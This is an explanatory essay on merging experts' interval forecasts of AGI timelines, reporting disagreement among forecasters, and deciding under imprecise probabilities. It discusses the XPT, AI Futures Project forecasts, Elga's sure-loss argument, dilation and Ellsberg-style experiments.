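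The envelope runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound, here 5% to 50%. It keeps every probability that at least one of the two forecasters takes seriously, which suits a reader who doesn't want to judge between them. But one forecaster can set a bound alone. If a third joined with 1% to 90%, that would become the envelope, and nobody who joined later could narrow it. A reader who sees only "5% to 50%" also can't tell that both original forecasters accept everything from 15% to 20%.

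The overlap is 15% to 20%. Using it as the combined forecast assumes that each forecaster was right to rule out everything outside his interval. That may be reasonable if they know different things, for example if one has seen unreleased AI systems and the other has studied how slowly firms adopt software. But it makes disagreement look like precision. The overlap is only five points wide, narrower than either forecaster's interval. If the second forecaster had said 20% to 50%, the overlap would have been exactly 20%, even though the two would agree on almost nothing.

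If he had said 30% to 50%, the two intervals would not overlap. An analyst should report the lack of overlap instead of switching to another method, because it means the two forecasters have different evidence, have different events in mind, or have ruled out too much.

Averaging the endpoints gives both forecasters equal weight and produces a lower bound of (5 + 15) / 2 = 10% and an upper bound of (20 + 50) / 2 = 35%. The merged interval contains every result someone could get by averaging a probability from the first interval with one from the second. It is 25 points wide, the average of the original widths, 15 and 35. The merged width is always the average of the original widths, so it doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasters are.

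| Method | 5–20% and 15–50% | 5–20% and 30–50% | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 5–50% | 5–50% | 10–70% | 10–70% |
| Overlap | 15–20% | none | 10–70% | none |
| Averaged endpoints | 10–35% | 17.5–35% | 10–70% | exactly 40% |

When forecasters' intervals don't overlap, both the envelope and the averaged endpoints include probabilities that every forecaster rejects. For example, if one forecaster gives 5% to 20% and another gives 30% to 50%, both methods include 25%.

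The envelope is the same for panels A and B, so publishing it alone repeats the newspaper's problem. Averaged endpoints alone make panel B look certain that the probability is 40%. Publishing both works better, because they match only if every forecaster gave the same interval, and a large gap between them is a sign of disagreement.

### Why a good average score doesn't show agreement

Suppose AGI arrives by the end of 2035. In panel B, the people who said 10% each get a Brier score of 0.81, and those who said 70% each get 0.09. The individual scores average 0.45. The panel's mean forecast of 40% scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, which is better by 0.09. That difference equals the variance of the ten forecasts, since each lies 0.3 from the mean and 0.3² = 0.09.

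This holds for any panel. Write pᵢ for each person's forecast, m for their mean and x for the outcome. Then

average of (pᵢ − x)² = (m − x)² + average of (pᵢ − m)².

This follows from writing pᵢ − x as (pᵢ − m) + (m − x) and squaring it. The cross term, 2(pᵢ − m)(m − x), averages to zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero. If AGI does not arrive, panel B's individual scores average 0.25 and its mean forecast scores 0.16, so the difference is again 0.09.

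The mean forecast therefore never scores worse than the members do on average. Disagreement did not make panel B's forecast better, because its mean scores 0.36, the same as panel A's members, who all answered 40%.

For the same reason, a good record for the mean forecast does not show that the panel agreed. Two panels with the same mean on every question get the same scores for their mean forecasts, however much their members differ. The average of the individual scores does not show agreement either. Ten people who all said 33% would have an average score of about 0.45 if AGI arrived, the same as panel B. But subtracting the mean forecast's score from the average individual score gives the variance of the panel's forecasts.

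The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for four months in 2022, with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-run questions. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that the two groups disagreed on most questions, and most of all on those about AI. Yet when the institute later scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the groups were about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, so averaging their forecasts could not have removed that error.

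### What existing panels report

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest AGI forecasts come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveyed in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both years are conditional on most of the panel coming to agree that AGI exists. Panelists first gave the probability that this would happen before 2100, and the median was 80% in both groups. They then gave the year in which they expected it to happen if it happened at all.

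The institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor.

Conditional on arrival before 2100, the experts also gave a 25% probability by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065. Someone who held all of these median answers would give AGI an unconditional probability of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Her unconditional median would be about 2057, assuming a straight line between the last two dates. So "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their confidence.

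The years 2039 and 2065 presumably describe a typical expert's own uncertainty, because each panel member gives quartiles in the surveys. They don't show how far apart the experts are. The same two years could come from a panel whose members all had a median of 2050 or from one whose medians ran from 2030 to 2090. The three-year gap between experts and superforecasters doesn't show this either, since two groups can have similar medians even if the members of each disagree widely.

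For questions from the panel's first three rounds, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports both the experts' individual uncertainty and their disagreement with each other. Its charts show bands of experts' medians, with a warning that these are not confidence intervals. It also combines all the experts' distributions into one, in which individual uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%. On one question, whether AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, the median is 60%, but a quarter of the experts give more than 81% and another quarter give less than 30%.

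A division like this is limited for interval forecasts because it needs one distribution per person. It can show panel B's disagreement but not panel A's indecision. For AGI by the end of 2035, both example panels have a total variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. In panel B, 0.15 of that is uncertainty within individuals (the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.7 × 0.3) and 0.09 is disagreement. In panel A, all 0.24 is uncertainty within individuals, but the result would be the same for ten people who were certain that the right probability was 40%.

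In the XPT, superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2097. Hadshar explains that each forecaster gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, so these ranges also seem to show how unsure a typical forecaster in each group was. The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, since participants stopped updating them a month before ChatGPT was released.

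The AI Futures Project instead publishes separate forecasts for named authors. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The group's timelines became slightly shorter again in August 2026. The forecasts in that August update are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown governments or companies might impose.

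Separate forecasts let readers see where an author departs from the shared model. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

But separate forecasts are not always independent. One input to the model is the time AI's benefit to programmers takes to double. Kokotajlo calculated about 3.6 months from surveys of Anthropic's employees but chose five, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher. He also became somewhat more confident because three methods of extrapolation gave similar dates. That agreement is some evidence, but he had guessed the inputs to all three methods, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

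Joint publications can hide differences that separate medians would show. Kokotajlo, Lifland and others wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. People who read the title as a shared prediction therefore attributed one author's early median to the whole group.

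### When the disagreement is about the word

Forecasters who give different dates for AGI may have different evidence, or may read the same evidence differently. They may also be forecasting different events. The XPT and a survey of its participants afterwards show how much this can matter:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system passes four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
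| Cheap AI can fully replace human labor, or changes the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| World output exceeds its previous yearly record by more than 15% | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

All three events have served as definitions of advanced, general or transformative AI. Superforecasters gave at least 50% by 2070 to passing the tests but only 13% to replacing human labor. This gap is much larger than the one between superforecasters and experts on the second event. The definitions may not explain all of it, because the later survey had no incentives for accuracy and more people answered it. But if an analyst put the first two rows on one chart of "AGI forecasts", the difference between them would mostly come from the definitions.

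Defining AGI by a test lets someone check whether an AI has passed, but the test may not measure what readers care about. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that an AI could easily meet the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Charts of individual forecasters have the same problem. FutureSearch (2026) tracks how well-known forecasters have changed their minds, using a single definition of AGI, and admits that the definition is a stretch for some of them.

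The best way to separate disagreement about definitions from disagreement about what will happen is to give every panelist the same list of definitions and ask for a probability for each. If the answers converge once the definition is fixed, differing definitions caused most of the spread. Any wide gaps that remain are disagreements about what will happen.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used a similar design to separate the sources of a different disagreement. They asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the US economy, first overall and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect the economy differently, and less because they expected AI to progress at different speeds.

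The study also found misleading agreement among economists. Their overall forecasts were fairly close together, but their forecasts under rapid progress were much further apart. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% a year if it occurs, while another gives it a 40% chance and expects 3%. If both expect 2% otherwise, they both forecast average growth of 2.4%, and a panel that published only the overall figures would report a consensus.

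### Should disagreement among experts make one person less sure?

In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that because experts persistently disagree, we should each hold a broad distribution over arrival dates. First, someone with a narrow distribution must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people see the matter more clearly, although among equals this happens half the time. Second, many of the experts hold broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for short timelines, has a median of 2030 for an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

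Ord's own median is 2038 for an AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. This date interval comes from a single distribution, which gives such an AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. Someone who refused to weight the experts would instead have a credal set, meaning a set of distributions.

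A reader can turn many people's opinions into one person's uncertainty by choosing how much weight to give each opinion. Suppose one expert gives an 80% interval of 2027 to 2033 and another gives 2040 to 2060. If the reader trusts them equally, and both have bell-shaped distributions, the reader's own 80% interval runs from about 2028 to 2056, which is wider than either expert's. Similarly, a reader who trusted both camps in panel B equally would assign a probability of 40% for the end of 2035, although no member of the panel does.

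Mixing is the wrong method if the experts differ because each has evidence that the others lack. Suppose everyone in panel B started at 40%. One camp then saw evidence that brought it down to 10%, and the other saw independent evidence that brought it up to 70%. The first piece of evidence divides the odds by 6, and the second multiplies them by 3.5. A reader who had both pieces would go from odds of 2:3 to 7:18, a probability of 28%, and would have no reason to be torn between 10% and 70%.

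Ord's best reply is probably that the disagreement is "lasting". People who publish their arguments and read each other's for years have shared most of their evidence, so if they still disagree, the cause is more likely to be how they weigh it. He adds that the experts come from many fields, and that no single person is well placed to judge all of their methods. A reader who can't combine the evidence therefore has to mix the experts' conclusions instead.

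The weights are harder to defend. Equal weights make sense when the reader has no reason to rank the experts. Experts and superforecasters scored about equally in the XPT, which offers some support for weighting the two groups equally, though only on short-run questions. A specialist who has found a specific error in someone's model need not give that person equal weight. A mixture also covers only the opinions that someone in the group holds, so it will not correct a mistake they all share, such as the one both XPT groups made about the pace of AI.

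Differences in definition also weaken part of the argument. Ord illustrates short timelines with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in January 2025 thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ord's example of long timelines is Ege Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Some of the gap may exist because the two forecasts describe different events. But Ord also shows 2023 forecasts in which Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil all answered the same question, about replacing 99% of remote jobs, and their medians were still very different.

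Ord points out that some apparent disagreement comes from quoting different parts of similar distributions. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Someone who wants to warn people might quote 2028, while someone who wants to reassure them might use the same forecast to say that it probably won't happen by then.

If all the experts followed Ord's advice, each would replace their own view with a mixture of everyone's, and panel B would become ten people who all say 40%. A later reader would see complete agreement and could not know that it came from two opposed camps. So experts can follow the advice in their own planning, but a survey should record what they thought before they adjusted for one another.

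The case for broad timelines doesn't depend much on treating expert disagreement as a reason for doubt. A reader who ignored every expert except Kokotajlo would still have an 80% interval of more than twenty years. The disagreement gives an outsider a good reason to use a wider interval, but it doesn't determine how much wider.

### What to print

A short report can keep disagreement and individual uncertainty apart. For the two example panels it would look like this:

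| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2035 | Same |
| Conditions | None | None |
| Forecasters | 10, who answered before seeing each other's forecasts | Same |
| Single forecasts | 40% from all ten | 10% from five, 70% from five |
| Median width of a person's own interval | 60 points | 0 points |
| Combined forecast | 40% (mean) | 40% (mean) |

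The table gives the width of people's intervals because the median of the bounds can mislead. In panel B, the median lower and upper bounds are both 40%, which would suggest that ten people were sure of 40%. The report should also state what the bounds mean. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) put named forecasters on one chart and had to rely on guesses to convert their various ranges into 80% intervals.

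With hundreds of forecasters, the row for single forecasts can give the range of the middle half of the answers. AI Impacts recommends wording like this for its surveys. For example, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, and the middle half of experts range from 1% to 60%. But the analysis pools people who were asked about tasks with people who were asked about occupations, so differences in question wording presumably account for some of that range. Reporting a separate range for each question would be safer.

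A panel that repeats its survey should compare answers from the same people each time, since the average can also change because different people responded. The Forecasting Research Institute compared ratings that the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart, using a ten-level scale of AI's likely impact by 2040. The experts' average rose by 0.2 levels. Across the whole group, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, which the average alone would not have shown.

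A small panel can print everyone's numbers. The forecaster who holds 10% to 40% and says 15% when pressed would get one line, "15%, own interval 10% to 40%", and readers could combine his answer with the others however they liked.

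## How to decide with an interval, and when a point would do

Suppose the forecaster who gives 10% to 40% runs a company. If AGI, as he defines it, arrives by the end of 2035 and the company is unprepared, it will lose 100 units of money. Preparing now costs 20 units and would prevent that loss.

If the probability of AGI is p, waiting has an expected loss of 100p, while preparing always has a loss of 20. The two are equal when p is 20%, so he should prepare above that threshold and wait below it. When pressed for one number, he says 15%, which gives waiting an expected loss of 15, so he should wait. His interval doesn't settle the choice, because the expected loss from waiting then ranges from 10 to 40, which includes values on both sides of 20.

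An interval of 25% to 40% would be enough for him to decide. The expected loss from waiting would be at least 25, so any probability in the interval would lead him to the right choice. In a choice like this one, having an interval instead of a point matters only if the interval spans the threshold.

The threshold for preparing depends on the costs and not on the forecast, so it makes sense to work it out before asking anyone for one. With 100 units at stake, the interval of 10% to 40% matters only if preparing costs between 10 and 40 units. At 5 units the decision-maker should prepare, and at 50 they should wait, whichever probability in the interval they use. If the threshold is 3%, a point forecast of 15% is enough to decide, provided the forecaster would reject anything as low as 3%. If it is 20%, the decision-maker also needs to know whether the forecaster would reject 25%.

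Choices about how much to spend are more sensitive to the probability. Suppose every 7 additional units of preparation halve the remaining loss. The best budget is then zero at a probability of 10%, about 4 units at 15% and about 14 units at 40%. Almost any difference in probability changes the best budget slightly, so even a narrow interval leaves a range of budgets that could be best.

### Choosing when the interval spans the threshold

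A rule called E-admissibility allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the credal set. Waiting is best under a distribution that gives 12%, and preparing is best under one that gives 30%, so the rule allows both and doesn't help in choosing between them.

A small discount doesn't settle the choice either. If preparing costs 19 units instead of 20, both options are still allowed. Someone whose probability was exactly 20% would have been indifferent at 20 units and would now prepare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this resistance to small improvements to distinguish indecision from indifference.

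Γ-maximin selects the option whose worst expected value over the credal set is highest. The worst expected loss is 40 for waiting and 20 for preparing, so he prepares. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares this rule to a game against nature, in which nature picks the distribution that hurts the player most. The same paper describes the opposite rule, Γ-maximax, which compares the best expected values. By that rule he waits, because the best expected loss from waiting is only 10.

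The drawback of Γ-maximin is that it ignores most of the credal set. He would still prepare if his interval ran from 0.1% to 40%. The rule can also reverse a choice because of something else he owns. Suppose he has shares that will gain 100 units if AGI arrives by the end of 2035. If he waits, the shares cancel the company's loss and he ends at zero either way. If he prepares, he ends 80 units ahead with AGI and 20 behind without it, so at a probability of 10% he expects to lose 10. Under Γ-maximin he should now wait, although every committee member's estimate of the benefit of preparing is still 100p − 20. A cautious person might reasonably reply that the shares already insure him against AGI, but then he has to list everything else he has at stake before he can apply the rule to a single decision.

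The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. If the worst case gets weight w, the value it assigns to waiting is a loss of

40w + 10(1 − w) = 10 + 30w.

This exceeds 20 when w is more than one third, so he prepares if he gives the worst case more than a third of the weight. His answer of 15% corresponds to a weight of one sixth.

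But the probability implied by a Hurwicz weight depends on the decision, so the weight is not equivalent to a point forecast. Suppose he is considering an investment that pays only if AGI arrives by the end of 2035. The worst case is now 10% and the best case is 40%, so with a weight of one sixth on the worst case he would value the investment as if the probability were 35%. He would therefore treat AGI as unlikely when it threatens him and as fairly likely when he would profit from it. He also needs a weight to use the rule, and his evidence about AI doesn't supply one.

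Maximality is more permissive than the other rules so far. It rules out an option only if a single other option has a higher expected value under every distribution. With two options it allows the same choices as E-admissibility, but with three it can allow more. Suppose the company can also take a half measure, which costs 12 units and halves the loss.

| Option | Expected loss at 10% | At 20% | At 40% |
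|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Half measure | 17 | 22 | 32 |
| Prepare fully | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The half measure is not best at any probability, because waiting beats it below 24% and full preparation beats it above 16%. E-admissibility therefore excludes it. Maximality allows it, because waiting does worse than the half measure at 40% and full preparation does worse at 10%. Every committee member would prefer one of the other two options, although allowing the half measure may appeal to someone who likes compromises.

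A still weaker rule, interval dominance, excludes an option only if its best expected value is below another option's worst. It would even allow him to wait and throw away 1 unit, because his expected loss would then run from 11 to 41, and 11 is less than the 20 units he would lose by preparing.

*A note against the maximality rule*, an August 2026 forum post, objects that maximality uses only the two ends of an interval. In its example, someone gives a probability of 45% to 65% that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Maximality allows her to support a pause, oppose it or do nothing, just as it would if her probability were exactly 50%. She may have felt that the evidence leaned towards a pause, but the rule makes no use of that. Likewise, an interval of 19% to 90% leaves the company's choice just as open as one of 1% to 21%.

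The bounds are also rough. If preparing costs 38 units, it is permissible under an interval of 10% to 40% but not under one of 10% to 37%, and few people could say which interval is theirs. One remedy is to ignore a small margin at each end, though someone has to choose its size. Then a probability that may not belong in the interval can't block a choice that is best under all the others.

Wide intervals make all of this worse. A commenter in the forum thread *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities decision* argues that if maximality is to let people decide with much less knowledge, "basically everything becomes permissible", and thinks that a worst-case rule leaves people choosing among options that all look catastrophic. The complaint about maximality already holds with an interval of 10% to 40% and three options.

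### Refusing a certain gain

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that no rule for intervals is acceptable, and that perfectly rational people therefore have exact probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a woman whose probability for some claim H, such as rain tomorrow, is 10% to 80%. Someone offers her two bets:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
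- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

She hears about both bets in advance. She decides on bet A and then immediately on bet B, learns nothing about H in between, and cares only about money. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5.

Bet A has a positive expected value if the probability of H is below 60%, and bet B does if it is above 40%. Every exact probability meets at least one of these conditions, so someone with an exact probability never wants to refuse both bets. The woman's interval spans both thresholds. Under E-admissibility, she can refuse each bet when it comes, and so could end up with nothing when she could have had $5. Elga considers this plainly irrational, though he admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

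These particular bets would not make the forecaster with 10% to 40% miss a sure gain, since bet A has a positive expected value throughout his interval. But Elga notes that a suitable pair exists for any interval. The forecaster would pay at most 10 cents for a $1 ticket on AGI and sell one for no less than 40 cents. If someone offers to sell him a ticket at 20 cents and then to buy one from him at 30 cents, he refuses both offers and misses a guaranteed 10 cents.

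Elga goes through the ways of preventing this. The woman could always bet on the midpoint of her interval, 45%. She would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and Elga asks why her evidence should determine an exact price if it is too vague to determine an exact probability. Or refusing bet A could narrow her interval to 60% to 80%, so that she then wants bet B, but she would have changed her mind about the weather without learning anything about it.

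She could also plan, when she refuses bet A, to accept bet B, and then stick to the plan. Elga objects that bet B has the same possible payoffs whether or not she was offered bet A first, so if she cares only about money, her earlier refusal shouldn't affect whether she may refuse bet B. He makes the same objection to the idea that each refusal is rational by itself and only the sequence is irrational.

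Isaac Levi, who defended indeterminate beliefs, accepted the consequence. In a passage Elga cites, Levi denies that a person must use the same distribution for two different decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

Elga (2012) has since conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, that his argument fails against one rule, Γ-maximin, because someone who follows it can predict her own later choice. If the woman has taken bet A, she faces an expected loss of $5 at the upper end of her interval. Adding bet B turns this into a certain gain of $5, so she will take it. If she has refused bet A, bet B by itself has an expected loss of $7.50 at the lower end, so she will refuse it too. When she is offered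 bet A, she is therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so she accepts.

People who prefer a permissive rule can avoid the loss by applying it to whole plans. The woman has four: take both bets, only A, only B, or neither. Taking both is better than taking neither under every distribution, so even maximality rules out taking neither. Elga's objection to plans still applies if the woman abandons her plan halfway, but it is a weak reason not to make one. A company can likewise review its decisions about AGI together. If one department refuses to buy the ticket at 20 cents and another refuses to sell it at 30, someone who sees both decisions will notice that the company missed a 10-cent gain.

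### When learning something widens the interval

Elga adds that Γ-maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. This can happen because of dilation, in which learning a fact turns an exact probability into an interval or widens an existing interval.

Suppose someone tosses two coins out of a gambler's sight. One coin is fair. The gambler knows only that the other coin's chance of heads, b, is between 20% and 80%. Her probability that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 50%. A friend who can see the coins then tells her that both landed the same way.

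For a committee member who believes a particular b, the probability of two heads is ½b and the probability of two tails is ½(1 − b). Given that the coins match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is

½b / (½b + ½(1 − b)) = b.

The gambler's probability for the fair coin goes from exactly 50% to an interval of 20% to 80%. If the friend had said that the coins differ, each committee member would have moved to 1 − b, and the interval would have been the same. She knows before he speaks that either answer will make her probability less precise.

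The widening is not irrational in itself. Once she knows that the coins match, the fair coin shows heads exactly when the other coin does, so she can't be more precise about one than about the other. The bounds are also the same whether she learns that the coins match or that they differ, so the interval doesn't show which she has learned. But a member with b = 70% moves up to 70% if they match and down to 30% if they differ.

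The problem arises when she has to act. Suppose she can pay $4 for a ticket that pays $10 if the fair coin landed heads. Before her friend speaks, the ticket has an expected gain of $1, so she buys it. After either answer, the most pessimistic member of the committee expects a loss of $2, so under Γ-maximin she refuses it. She can foresee that if she listens, she will refuse the ticket and gain nothing, so she should pay up to $1 to keep her friend quiet.

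Yet no committee member would pay to avoid hearing whether the coins match. The member with b = 70% would buy the ticket if they match, expecting to gain $3, and refuse it if they differ. The two answers are equally likely, so this member expects to gain $1.50 by listening and only $1 by not listening. Members with b close to 50% would buy the ticket after either answer, so they expect to gain $1 whether or not they listen.

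Dilation matters to a company that wants to postpone its decision until it knows more. More research on AI may be worth its cost, but it isn't guaranteed to narrow the interval, and someone who follows Γ-maximin may have a reason not to read it.

### Acting on a best guess

Someone could avoid these difficulties by choosing one probability and acting on it. In August 2026, the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) brought together responses to Anthony DiGiovanni. He argues that people who want to benefit everyone, across the whole future, have no good reason to prefer any action over any other, since many of the consequences haven't occurred to them and any exact estimate would be arbitrary. One response recommends acting as if one had exact probabilities, even without writing them down, and gives five defences:

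- Ordinary decisions have the same problem. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a sandwich, and people still eat sandwiches.
- People can have good reasons that they can't state. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it.
- Someone may yet find a formal theory for such cases. Work on logical induction, which studies how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign probabilities to unproven statements, has made some progress.
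- Difficulty in forecasting is a matter of degree, from dice through geopolitics to the far future. Forecasters give exact probabilities for geopolitical events without any general theory of why those events are predictable.
- Unknown considerations cancel out in expectation. If someone hides two piles of objects, an observer can reasonably expect neither to be heavier, even though they almost certainly don't weigh the same.

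DiGiovanni replies to the sandwich argument that nearly all real beliefs are imprecise, but near-term choices are often insensitive to the imprecision. A diner's probability that the sandwich will kill her might run from one in a billion to one in ten million, and she should eat it either way. For effects on the far future, he thinks the range of estimates is so wide that an action does good on some and harm on others. He therefore agrees that the difference is one of degree. In terms of the company's decision, the sandwich interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold, while the far-future interval spans it.

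The idea that unknowns cancel out is harder to settle. DiGiovanni imagines someone who can't tell whether pausing AI would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, and who gives some weight to an open letter for a pause with nearly 34,000 signatures. If her reasons balanced exactly, 40,000 signatures would make her favour a pause. He thinks such a small addition should leave her undecided. The defender of best guesses disagrees, saying he would have learned something if the number had grown faster than he expected. This is the same dispute as over the 1-unit discount on preparation, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

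"Near-term" is only a rough guide to which decisions are safe. The end of 2035 is nine years away, but the company's interval still spans its threshold. On expected losses alone, DiGiovanni's reply gives the company no reason to prepare or to wait.

Even someone who accepts intervals has a strong practical reason to act on a best guess. If the forecaster always acts on 15%, he never violates E-admissibility, because 15% is in his credal set. He also never misses a sure gain by refusing both of Elga's bets, and he never pays to avoid information. But he can't tell a colleague who acts on 25%, and so prepares, that she has made a mistake, because he has no evidence that 15% is the right number.

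### A contest between precise and imprecise players

Another way to compare the approaches is to see which makes more money. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis simulated players betting on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, the players saw four new tosses and could then bet on another. The computer drew a price δ between 0 and 1 at random. A player could bet on heads, to win 1 − δ or lose δ; bet on tails, to win δ or lose 1 − δ; or abstain. Each test consisted of 1,000 games, and the coins had a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of heads.

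The precise player, called Stan, started by treating every possible bias as equally likely and always chose the option with the highest expected payoff. The imprecise players started with a range of opinions, from strongly favouring tails to strongly favouring heads, and followed nine different decision rules. All players saw the same tosses and prices.

Stan earned significantly more on average across the games and coins. He consistently beat the imprecise players when the coin was strongly biased. With other coins, some of them matched him, but none did better. He also avoided a net loss more often, which is surprising because caution is one of the usual arguments for imprecise probabilities. Often, the players who abstained missed bets that Stan won, and so had no earlier winnings to cover later losses.

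This example shows why a wide starting range narrows slowly. Suppose an imprecise player's opinions range from that of someone who has already seen 1 head in 10 tosses to that of someone who has seen 9 in 10. (These figures are illustrative, not the study's.) After four heads in a row, the player's probability of heads on the next toss runs from 5/14 to 13/14, or 36% to 93%. Stan's rule gives (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%. If the price is 60 cents, Stan bets on heads, while a player who bets only when the whole interval is on one side of the price does not bet. After 36 heads in 40 tosses, the interval is 74% to 90% and Stan is at 88%, so they would usually make the same bet.

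The researchers call the trade-off between representing ignorance and making good decisions the "ambiguity dilemma". It also arises beyond the nine rules they tried. In *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues found the same dilemma under Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign weight to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. In *Ambiguity, coherence and performance*, Peden and colleagues conclude that another alternative, Alpha Cut, doesn't solve the problem either, though they see hope for some other theory.

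These results are good evidence against wide intervals in repeated bets with quick feedback, but weaker evidence about AGI forecasts. Stan saw thousands of tosses, while the company faces a single question, whether AGI arrives by the end of 2035, and will have made its decision long before the answer is known. Stan also had a good starting opinion. A precise player who began as if he had seen 1 head in 10 tosses would be at 36% after four heads, and would bet on tails at a price of 60 cents. So the results compare intervals with a sensible point forecast, and the company doesn't know whether 15% is one. The researchers do not think their results are a reason to abandon imprecise probabilities.

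### How readers act on a range

The forecaster may not be the one who decides. If he publishes an interval of 10% to 40%, readers with their own thresholds for acting have to turn it into a choice, and they may not do that the way he would.

The best-known experiments on choices of this kind come from a problem that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is exactly one third, while the chance of drawing blue is somewhere between zero and two thirds, with a midpoint of one third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and that many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No exact probability for blue can explain both choices, since the first requires blue to be less likely than red and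 the second requires it to be more likely.

So people can treat a range differently from a point at its middle, and many avoid the range. Γ-maximin would produce this pattern. For the company, the pattern suggests that readers who see "10% to 40%" would prepare more readily than readers who see "25%", because preparing has a known cost and waiting does not. But some later experiments found the pattern less common than researchers had assumed. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer a different explanation, in which people suspect that whoever offers the bet has influenced the odds. People might not have that suspicion about a forecast from someone with nothing to gain.

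Forecasters may also worry that a range will make them look incompetent. The best evidence comes from five UK surveys with 5,780 participants by van der Bles and colleagues (2020), which AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* describes. Participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK or of tigers in India. Some saw the figure alone, some with a numerical range, and some with a statement in words that it was uncertain. In the last survey, BBC News ran three versions of an article on new labour market statistics, and 1,700 readers responded.

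In the first four surveys, the numerical range slightly reduced trust in the figure and did not significantly change trust in its source. Stating the uncertainty in words reduced trust in the figure more, and also slightly reduced trust in the source. The BBC survey showed smaller effects, and none of the changes in trust were significant. These results suggest that a forecaster who is worried about his reputation should print the bounds instead of writing "very uncertain". The surveys were about measured facts, though, and a range for the number of tigers contains a true value that someone could count. They also measured trust, not choices, so they don't show whether a range would lead more readers to prepare.

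Some readers will take the midpoint. In the forum comment *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, a reader considers a forecast of 10% to 40%. He thinks the forecaster should have combined the analysis into one number or stated the conditions for each end. Without either, he would weigh the ends equally and use 25%. Given the company's costs, he would prepare, while the forecaster, acting on his own estimate of 15%, would wait.

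A simple experiment could show how common this is. Researchers would describe the company's decision and give randomly chosen groups a forecast of "15%", "25%" or "10% to 40%". People given the range would probably be using the midpoint if they prepared about as often as those given 25%, and guarding against the upper bound if they prepared more often. The researchers should also vary the amounts, because at a cost of 5 or 50 units all three groups ought to make the same choice.

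## Why the Brier score does not carry over to intervals

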